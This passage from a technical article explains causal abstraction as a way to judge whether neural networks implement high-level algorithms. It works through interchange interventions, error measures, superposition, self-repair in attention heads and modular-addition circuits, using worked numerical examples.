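A convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference between a model and the system it describes. Suppose an upstairs switch and a downstairs switch control a lamp, which is on when exactly one of them is up. If the upstairs switch is up half the time at random, the lamp has a 50% chance of being on wherever someone puts the downstairs switch. A model in which the downstairs switch does nothing predicts the same probabilities, so it counts as an exact transformation, even though flipping that switch always changes the lamp. Beckers and Halpern's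 "uniform" transformations have to work for every distribution over the background conditions. The false model fails this test, because if the upstairs switch is always down, the lamp is on exactly when the downstairs switch is up.

Another problem is that the modeller chooses $\omega$ separately from $\tau$, so they can pair interventions that have little to do with each other. Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. In one of their examples, a low-level model has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting its total, but forcing one voter to vote yes doesn't correspond to any high-level intervention, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33.

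Constructive abstraction is the strictest notion in their series and the one they expect to be most useful. The modeller sorts the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap, one for each high-level variable, with an optional leftover group that the high-level model ignores. For each high-level variable, a map turns the joint values of its group into a value of that variable. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if the overall maps built from these make it an exact transformation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such abstraction breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Treating every activation of the carry unit above 0.5 as a 1 is an example of merging values.

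### Merged states with different effects

The crude adder fails because it merges values that have different high-level effects. Both 12 and 19 round down to 10, but adding 5 to them gives 17 and 24, which round down to 10 and 20. The abstract invariance condition rules this out by requiring that if two low-level states translate into the same high-level state, the mechanisms produce results from them that also translate into the same high-level values.

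*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a nutritionist who adds two kinds of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, into a total. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind went up. Xia and Bareinboim note that researchers who use abstractions generally assume that the values they combine have the same effect, although this is hard to verify without knowing the true mechanisms. Methods that compress data into fewer numbers violate this assumption whenever the lost information affects later variables.

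Xia and Bareinboim handle such lossy abstractions by treating a high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level interventions it could stand for. In their main example, two companies sell three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 3 pay 90% of claims, and plan 2 pays only 10%. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and an analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. The chance that a customer with a cheap plan makes a successful claim therefore depends on the mix of cheap plans the company sells. At the first company, 80% of cheap plans are plan 1, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the second company, only 20% are plan 1, so the chance is 0.26.

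They call the resulting high-level model a projected abstraction, and they prove that one can always construct it so that it agrees with the low-level model on every question that the high-level variables can express. In the low-level model, the company affects a claim only through the plan it sells. To be exact, the high-level model needs an extra arrow straight from the company to the claim, because the company's identity is evidence of which cheap plan the customer has. A reader could mistake this arrow for a sign that the companies treat identical plans differently. The probabilities also depend on the sales mix. If the first company stopped selling plan 1, its figure for cheap plans would fall from 0.74 to 0.10, although every plan would still pay as before.

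### A network that matches its circuit

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define what it is for a system to implement a computation. One of its examples is a small network, with weights set by hand, whose task is to compare two pairs of objects and answer yes if both pairs match or both differ. Psychologists use versions of this task to test abstract thought. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children succeed after some help from symbols, while pigeons have not shown success.

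If each object is a 0 or a 1, there are 16 possible inputs $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$. The high-level model is a circuit with three gates. $B_1$ is 1 if $x_1 = x_2$ and 0 otherwise, $B_2$ does the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$, and the answer $C$ is 1 (yes) if $B_1 = B_2$.

The network has no gates. Its first hidden layer computes $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$, $x_3 - x_4$ and $x_4 - x_3$, and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The first two units therefore add up to $p = |x_1 - x_2|$ and the other two to $q = |x_3 - x_4|$. After one more hidden layer, the output is

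$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big).$$

The paper prints the last weights as +0.99. This must be a slip, because two differing pairs would then give 1.98, which counts as a no. The larger version of the network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has the minus sign.

The state map sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first two hidden units are equal and to 0 otherwise, and it sets $B_2$ the same way from the other two. It drops the second hidden layer and maps an output of 0 to yes and any positive output to no. If both pairs match, $y = 0$. If both differ, the sum inside the ReLU is −1.98, so $y$ is again 0. If only one pair differs, $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, which maps to no. The circuit is therefore an exact abstraction of the network, but this depends on counting an output as small as 0.01 as a no.

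With inputs of 0 and 1, the network could have used $|p - q|$ alone and had a margin of 1. The subtraction becomes useful when differences vary in size. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the pairs differ by 2 and by 1. Then $|p - q|$ is 1, which would wrongly count as a no, but 1 − 0.99 × 3 is negative, which correctly counts as a yes. Like the calculator, the network carries out its function exactly within a range, here as long as no pair differs by more than 199. If one pair differs by 200 and the other by 1, the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which wrongly counts as a no.

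An interchange intervention tests whether the first two hidden units play the role of $B_1$, which correct answers alone don't show. It runs the network on one input (the base) while giving some of its units the state they have on another input (the source). Take the base (0, 0, 1, 0), where only the second pair differs, and the source (1, 0, 0, 0), where only the first does. Copying the source's first two hidden units into the base run changes $p$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $q$ at 1, so the answer changes from no to yes. Setting $B_1$ to 0 in the circuit while $B_2$ is 0 changes its answer in the same way.

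Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions for which the network's output matches the circuit's prediction. If base and source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy. In this network, the output matches the prediction for all 256 combinations of base and source when the intervention is on $B_1$, so the IIA is 1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that confirms an exact match for their larger version, which compares three shapes. That version has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for a single intermediate variable and 531,441 for both variables at once.

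A network trained by gradient descent is unlikely to give such a tidy result. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers found the same circuit in a trained network only after rotating the coordinates of its activations, because the variables were spread over shared units. For large models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the practical aim is approximate abstraction, and gives the share of matching interchange interventions as a measure of its degree.

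### Measuring the mismatch

To see what such a measure can hide, suppose someone changes the weight on $q$ from −0.99 to −1.01. The output becomes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99p - 1.01q\big).$$

If the first pair matches and the second differs, the sum inside the ReLU is now −0.01 instead of 0.01, and the network outputs yes when it should output no. The network is still correct in the other cases, so it fails on 4 of the 16 inputs. An interchange intervention on the first pair's units takes $p$ from the source and $q$ from the base, so it fails when the source's first pair matches and the base's second pair differs. If base and source are uniformly random, this happens a quarter of the time, so the IIA is 0.75.

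Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define a stricter measure, the distance between a low-level and a high-level model. For every allowed intervention and background condition, one computes the high-level state twice, once by intervening and then translating, and once by translating and then intervening. The distance is the largest gap between the two results. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$ if this distance is at most $\alpha$, and an exact abstraction if the distance is zero. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the altered network has the maximum error of 1, the same as a network that got every input wrong.

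Beckers and colleagues also define less strict measures for probabilistic models. One averages the gap over background conditions but still takes the worst case over interventions. Another gives the probability that the gap exceeds some threshold, which suits people who mind large errors but not small ones. The framework of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues covers all of these by letting the user choose how to compare two high-level states, how likely each intervention is, and which statistic to report. IIA is the average when the comparison is only whether the outputs match. For the crude adder, the gap is 10 when the last digits produce a carry and 0 otherwise. A carry occurs for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5, the worst-case error is 10, and the two routes agree 55% of the time.

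Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also fit LIME into this framework, as a case where one intervenes only on the inputs and compares only the outputs. Even a perfect score on that measure leaves the causal structure between inputs and outputs untested.

All three choices can change how a network is judged, and the distribution of inputs is the easiest to overlook. If the altered network compares random whole numbers from 1 to 100 instead of zeros and ones, it still gives the wrong answer whenever the first pair matches and the second differs. But two random numbers from that range match only 1% of the time, so this error is rare.

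| Measure for the altered network | Inputs 0 or 1 | Inputs 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| IIA for the first pair's variable | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Average error if one always sets the first pair to "match" | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Worst-case error | 1 | 1 |

With the larger numbers, the network has a high IIA of 0.99, but setting the first pair's units to "match" makes it wrong 99% of the time, because the second pair nearly always differs. IIA measurements seldom include this state, because the sources are drawn from the same distribution as the bases.

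Whether the circuit is an exact abstraction of even the original network depends on which interventions are allowed. No input makes the first two hidden units both equal to 1, but an experimenter could set them to these values. The state map would translate this as a matching pair because the units are equal, while the rest of the network would receive $p = 2$. If the second pair matches, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no, although the circuit predicts yes. The invariance condition fails because the map merges (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have different effects. The circuit is an exact abstraction only if we exclude states that no input produces. Interchange interventions exclude them automatically because they copy states from real runs.

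Beckers and colleagues see a similar need to set aside far-fetched interventions in systems other than neural networks. Superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could bring its average temperature to 70°F, but nobody who sets a thermostat means this. They therefore let the modeller weight the low-level versions of an intervention by likelihood, much as Xia and Bareinboim weight the cheap plans by sales.

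The user also chooses the metric, which Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave open because the choice depends on the application. Someone who doesn't care about a variable can give it a weight of zero. For example, one can compare the outputs of the two networks as plain numbers, in which case they never differ by more than 0.01 on inputs of 0 and 1.

Worst-case error is the right measure for someone who needs a guarantee, but it seems too blunt for comparing explanations of large networks, because a single bad input can push it to the maximum. Average error distinguishes them better, but it means little unless the researcher also reports the distribution of inputs and the interventions used. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that the standard could vary within one system, requiring a perfect match on inputs where safety depends on it and allowing a looser match elsewhere.

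### Splitting an approximate abstraction

One can naturally think of an approximate abstraction as an exact abstraction plus some error. Beckers and colleagues give the ideal gas law as an example. One first pretends that molecules collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replaces their kinetic energies with a temperature, which is an abstraction.

The order of the steps affects the error. Abstracting exactly and then approximating the high-level model to within $\alpha$ gives a total error of at most $\alpha$. If the low-level model is approximated first, the translation can magnify the error. Beckers and colleagues prove that the error is then at most $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which the translation stretches a difference. In the example of the two networks with inputs of 0 and 1, the approximation error is 0.01, but the state map translates outputs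 of 0.01 and 0 into no and yes, which are 1 apart. So $k$ is 100, and the bound of 100 × 0.01 = 1 equals the actual error.

Conversely, any approximate abstraction with a constructive state map can, in one sense, be split into these two steps. Beckers and colleagues prove that the high-level model is always an exact abstraction of some low-level model with the same variables and allowed interventions as the real one, but possibly different mechanisms. In Norton's terms, an approximation of this kind can always become an idealisation, because there is always an ideal system that the description fits.

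The theorem puts no limit on how far the ideal system is from the real one, so the existence of an ideal system is no evidence that a functional description is a good one. For the altered network, the original network can serve as the ideal system, and the two differ only in the weight on $q$. The theorem would also supply an ideal system for a network that had nothing in common with the circuit, but that system's mechanisms might be completely different from the network's.

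If the high-level variables overlap, there may be no ideal system. For example, the low-level variables could be $A$, $B$ and $C$, with high-level variables that record whether $A$ differs from $B$ and whether $B$ differs from $C$. The high-level model always predicts that neither pair differs. For this prediction to be exactly right, setting $A$ would have to change $B$, and setting $B$ would have to change $A$, which is impossible in a model without causal loops.

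One can also leave the low-level model alone and correct the high-level one. With inputs of 0 and 1, the altered network exactly implements a circuit whose last gate answers yes unless the first pair differs and the second matches. That circuit is at the maximum distance from the original circuit, since they give opposite answers when only the second pair differs. The mismatch is thus tiny if one blames the network's weights and as large as possible if one blames the circuit. (Whether the network is making errors or running a different circuit is a further question, which Geiger, Harding and Icard connect with misrepresentation.)

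Correcting the high-level model isn't always possible either, even with a constructive map. Suppose $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, and a modeller merges $X_1$ and $X_3$ into one variable. The merged variable then both influences $X_2$ and depends on it, so no model without loops can be exact. An analyst could make this mistake with a neural network by assigning units from an early and a late layer to the same high-level variable.

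Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, identify conditions under which an exact high-level model exists and researchers can learn it from low-level measurements without first proposing a candidate. They assume that many low-level variables share the same causes and effects, so that a few hidden factors carry all the influence between them. Under this assumption, they prove that a model of the factors alone is a uniform transformation of the low-level model. To make the factors identifiable, they also assume that each factor has some low-level variables that influence it and no other factor, and some that it alone influences. They test the method on simulated systems with a known answer and on a network that does arithmetic. The proof does not apply to a system in which some influence bypasses the factors.

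## Why the parts of a trained network fall short of the function

In a trained network, some influence nearly always bypasses the variables of a functional description. The simplest reason is that the network's parts, like those of many other systems, work mostly on their own but still affect one another a little.

### Weak links between parts

Economists often study one market as though nothing outside it mattered, although they know this is seldom quite true. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) examines systems for which this shortcut nearly works. In these nearly decomposable systems, the variables fall into groups, with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. An example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles.

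Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and no heat escapes from the building. Heat flows between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per degree of difference, and between one cubicle of each room at a rate of 0.01. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the temperatures in the first room, and $B_1$ is the temperature on the other side of the wall from $A_2$, then

$$\frac{dA_1}{dt} = A_2 - A_1, \qquad \frac{dA_2}{dt} = (A_1 - A_2) + 0.01(B_1 - A_2),$$

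and the equations for the second room mirror these. They have two time scales. A difference inside a room shrinks to about 37% of its size in 0.5 units of time, while a difference between the rooms takes about 100 units to shrink as much.

If the first room's cubicles start at 24 and 16 degrees and the second room's at 12 and 8, with the 16-degree and 12-degree cubicles next to the wall between the rooms, then after five units of time the first room's cubicles differ by only 0.05 degrees, while the averages of the two rooms still differ by 9.5 degrees. One thermometer per room is now enough for most purposes, but "the first room has one temperature" never becomes exactly true, because the room loses heat only through its second cubicle, which stays cooler than the first by about 0.5% of the difference between the rooms.

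Each group in a system like this settles almost independently in the short run. In the long run, the other groups affect it almost entirely through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) related the accuracy of this approximation to the strongest coupling between groups. In the building, raising the rate between the rooms from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the lasting gap inside a room from 0.5% to 5% of the difference between the rooms. At a rate of 0.5 the gap is 24%, and a single temperature no longer describes each room well.

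The theory doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. Most of them process an input in a fixed number of steps, so their parts may not have time to settle, and a later layer can amplify a small influence. But the basic problem is the same. In a transformer, each head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later components read, so any component can weakly influence any later one. Only the weights keep a component from responding to information it doesn't need, and training rarely reduces that response to exactly zero.

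### Features that share directions

Influences also mix within a single layer if the network stores more features there than the layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". This kind of storage is called superposition, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey what researchers know about it. In the usual model, the layer's activations are a sum

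$$h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_dw_d,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. To read feature 1, one measures how far $h$ extends along $w_1$, which gives

$$f_1 + f_2(w_2 \cdot w_1) + \dots + f_d(w_d \cdot w_1).$$

All the terms after the first are interference. The overlap $w_2 \cdot w_1$ is zero if the two directions are perpendicular, but a space with $m$ dimensions can contain at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap.

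The overlaps can be small, however. Two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, with either sign. In 768 dimensions, the width of the language model GPT-2 small, this is about 0.036. Careful placement can't improve on this much if there are very many features, because the largest overlap among $d$ directions is always at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}},$$

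which approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$ as $d$ grows.

Whether interference does harm depends on how many features are active together. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and the next layer treats a reading above 0.5 as a 1. If feature 1 is absent and one other feature is present, the reading is about 0.036 instead of 0, and the threshold removes the error. If 20 other features are present and their overlaps with feature 1 have random signs, the errors partly cancel and typically total about $0.036 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.16$. But if all 20 overlaps are positive, the total is 0.72 and the next layer wrongly treats feature 1 as present. Ruling this out from the size of the overlaps alone would require $20/\sqrt{m} \leq 0.5$, so the number of dimensions $m$ would have to be at least 1,600. Interference is dangerous when features that regularly occur together push the reading in the same direction.

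A network may do better overall by accepting some interference between features. In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues give, one unit stores two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The next layer reads the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are right unless both features are present, in which case $h$ is 0 and so are both readings. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the expected squared error is 0.0002. A unit that stored one feature perfectly and always read the other as absent would have an error of 0.01, which is 50 times as large. Minimising squared error therefore favours the shared unit, although its activation no longer represents a single feature.

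Small networks trained on artificial features learn such arrangements. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, which Shi and colleagues review, the networks gave some features their own dimension, represented others in shared directions, and dropped the rest. How a network treated a feature depended on how rare and how important the feature was. The evidence from large models is less direct, because nobody knows their features in advance and the methods for finding them make errors.

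A neuron that responds to several features isn't proof of superposition either. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites such mixed responses, in attention heads as well as neurons, as a reason not to treat a network's architectural components as its natural parts. Rotation only makes those components the wrong parts to describe, but under superposition even the right directions carry traces of other features.

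### Parts that compensate for one another

Ablation can fail to reveal what a part does if another part can do the same job. Suppose a margin equals the larger of two components' contributions, and both contribute 3. Ablating either one leaves the margin at 3, so each seems irrelevant, but ablating both brings it to 0.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small with the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. Three attention heads, called name movers, help to write "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the intact margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

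*The Hydra Effect* (2023) had already reported that when an attention layer is missing, another attention layer has a larger effect. It also raised the question of whether to attribute the output to the layer that produces the effect in the intact network or to the circuits that take over. The finding was puzzling because a model in normal use never loses a layer, so a backup seemed unnecessary.

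Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for later components compensating for ablated attention heads in several models on ordinary training text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed such compensation. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the contribution removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain it.

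Rushing and Nanda found that a transformer's final normalisation can partly compensate for a removed head, even if no other component changes its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by less, which scales up what remains. If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the remaining vector is scaled up by 2%, the new logit is $1.02 \times 14.5 = 14.79$, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of the compensation to this effect.

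Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, challenge the idea that the rest comes from components that switch on after damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the signal in these core neurons gradually. They set a dose $\lambda$ to 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one, and −1 for the signal from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Within this range, the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line,

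$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda.$$

A component that switched on only after the signal was lost would instead have stayed flat and then risen. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component supported the verdict more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights, because many oppose the verdict in the intact model and ablating the core only relaxes that opposition. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of the response range.

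The law may still be consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that a backup can be dormant until the main heads are gone. A component with $c = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core's signal is neutral, so it appears to switch on even though it follows the same line throughout. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the circuit for the John and Mary sentence followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Their account could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because replacing an activation with zero or an average gives a different dose on each prompt.

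The true-or-false experiments cover only one task and one position in the text, and the researchers chose the later components because their weights linked them to words for truth and falsity. The experiments therefore don't show that one mechanism explains compensation on ordinary text. But in either account, a component's contribution depends on the state of the others, so no single ablation can measure its role.

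Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. On the circuit in GPT-2 small, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure was only about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing. A description such as "this head moves the name" should therefore include which other heads are working.

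### What training selects for

Training could in principle remove most of this untidiness, but this would do little to lower a loss that ignores internal organisation. The loss also does not determine what the network does on inputs outside the training data.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates both kinds of freedom with the function $y = |x|$. A network can compute it for every $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If one shared weight scales the result, changing that weight changes the slope on both sides and keeps the function symmetric. Most ReLU networks that learn the function from examples between −1 and 1 fail outside that interval and lose the symmetry when a weight changes. The examples don't determine what the network should do outside the interval, because a repeating triangle wave fits them equally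 well.

The difference affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a new slope and back, using only positive inputs, and then tested them on negative ones. The hand-built symmetric networks forgot much less than the others, although a large enough change of slope could break them too.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from slightly mutated versions. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to copy that picture. In the evolved network, early layers contain symmetrical patterns that later layers build on,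 and changing a single weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network's internal patterns are a patchwork, and changing its weights distorts the picture.

They propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A fractured network handles one regularity, such as left–right symmetry, with several separate mechanisms. In an entangled network, functions that should be independent affect each other. Training covered the whole picture of the skull, so untested inputs can't explain these faults, as they could in the example of $|x|$. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation as two representations agreeing on observed data but disagreeing under intervention.

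The evidence that large language models have this problem is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, from 2020, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. They infer that the model used different mechanisms for different objects, but a single adding mechanism with unreliable inputs could make the same mistake. Such errors also become rarer in larger models, though Kumar and colleagues point out that this might only hide the fracture.

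The trained skull network might also look tidier in different coordinates. Kumar and colleagues think this unlikely, because moving the weights in random directions also distorted the trained network's picture but changed the evolved network's picture in meaningful ways. In other networks, a change of coordinates does reveal separate parts. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks, which update their activations over time, on 11 tasks. They then looked for a double dissociation between two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In a double dissociation, ablating one part harms only the first task and ablating another harms only the second.

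In networks with the tanh activation function, ablating groups of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0. Rotating the coordinates before ablating raised the score to 0.37, and using a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. With a different activation function, softplus, ablating individual neurons already gave 0.59. This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce separable parts, though separation was easier because the two tasks shared no computation. Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in vision models, and grammar from meaning in language models. They tested these separations mainly by checking which inputs had similar activations, so the results are better evidence of how the models store information than of how they use it.

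Another explanation for the skull is that the evolved network had better wiring. Picbreeder's networks grew from small ones and were sparse, whereas Kumar and colleagues trained a densely connected version. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring, drew new random weights and retrained the network by gradient descent, and some of the symmetry returned. They got clearer patterns by starting from a dense network and repeatedly removing one of each pair of units with similar activations. For each picture, this worked best at a particular intermediate depth.

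Do and colleagues compared the networks by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. For the skull, 63% of the evolved network's weights passed, compared with at most 18% for the pruned networks. The figures were 86% and 28% for a butterfly, and 57% and 24% for an apple. Three standard pruning methods scored 0. The test is imperfect, since a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes, but the gap is large. Wiring explains part of the difference between the evolved and trained networks, but much of it remains unexplained.

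Training can also encourage units to form clusters directly. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes doing this by adding a penalty for long connections. It distinguishes these structural modules, which are more densely connected internally than to each other, from functional modules, which do specialised and fairly independent work. The penalty encourages only structural modules, so researchers still have to test what each cluster does.

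Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead rewarded regular activations. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. On the pictures from Picbreeder, this produced visibly more regular patterns with almost the same output. Regular patterns aren't necessarily separate functions. The penalty also measurably affected learning. They trained transformers on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only remainders after division by 97. In a typical run without the penalty, the transformer got at least 99% of its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 steps to reach 99% on problems outside the training set.

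That run already used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and is known to speed up this delayed learning. Adding the new penalty cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12. Even without the penalty, regular patterns slowly emerge inside such networks, such as the roughly sinusoidal neurons in one well-studied case. For tens of thousands of steps, accuracy on the training problems shows almost none of this change.

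## Modular addition: a clean algorithm built from approximate parts

Sinusoidal neurons also appear in the small networks that researchers understand best, which add whole numbers modulo $n$. These networks can compute every sum correctly even though almost none of their parts carries out its function exactly.

Adding modulo $n$ means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 = 113 + 37. Each input is a whole number from 0 to $n-1$, so for $n = 113$ there are only 12,769 pairs, and researchers can check them all. The network's answer is whichever of the $n$ candidates has the highest score, or logit.

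### The clock and the pizza

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer did this task by rotation. It placed the numbers around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi fa/n$ for some whole number $f$, called the frequency. It then combined the two inputs' angles and gave each candidate answer $k$ the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(k-a-b)}{n},$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $k$ is the right answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the clock algorithm and described a second one. To add two angles, a network has to multiply their sines and cosines, which attention can help it to do. They fixed the attention weights of some networks so that attention couldn't help, and those networks averaged the two points on the circle instead.

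The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Zhong and colleagues compared the regions around these lines to slices of pizza. The score is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi f(k-a-b)}{n},$$

where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the algorithm can't tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

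Zhong and colleagues tested a pizza network with $n = 59$ by keeping one of its circles at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six. Some circles worked best for pairs of numbers that were nearly opposite on another circle.

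The individual steps of the pizza algorithm are approximate too. One version that Zhong and colleagues give uses $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ to approximate $\cos 2t$, with an error of up to 0.17. Trained networks use similar but more complicated approximations.

Later work has blurred the distinction between the two algorithms. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the overall scores of a supposed pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula ($R^2$ of 0.98, against 0.86). Most of the network's neurons respond mainly to one frequency but also weakly to twice that frequency. The weak response raises the right answer's score when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza formula gives it the lowest score, and reduces it when they are close together. An analyst who dropped these small terms would therefore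 get the wrong formula for the output.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type. If a network had already added the angles, these inputs would lie on a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as they would if the network had only added the two points. The researchers conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

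That finding is about an early stage of the computation, and the two networks still score answers differently. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. Their measure runs from 0, if the score depends only on that difference, to 1, if the difference is irrelevant. The pizza network got 0.17 and the clock network got 0.85. Whether the networks run the same algorithm depends on whether this gap between them counts as a detail.

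### Exact and approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat it as a detail. They propose a single description for both kinds of network, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If $n$ is a product of factors that share no divisors, the theorem guarantees that the remainders after dividing by each factor determine a number modulo $n$. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If an answer from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder.

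A neuron with a suitable frequency can respond to a coset. Modulo 66, the wave $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/66)$ repeats every six numbers, so it has exactly the same value at every multiple of 6. But modulo 67, which is prime, the same frequency gives 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12. The numbers 0, 6 and 12 form an approximate coset, which McCracken and colleagues define as a run of numbers separated by a fixed step, chosen so that each step moves the wave by the smallest possible amount.

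In their model, a neuron in the first layer has the activation

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi f(a-s)}{n} + \cos\frac{2\pi f(b-t)}{n}\right),$$

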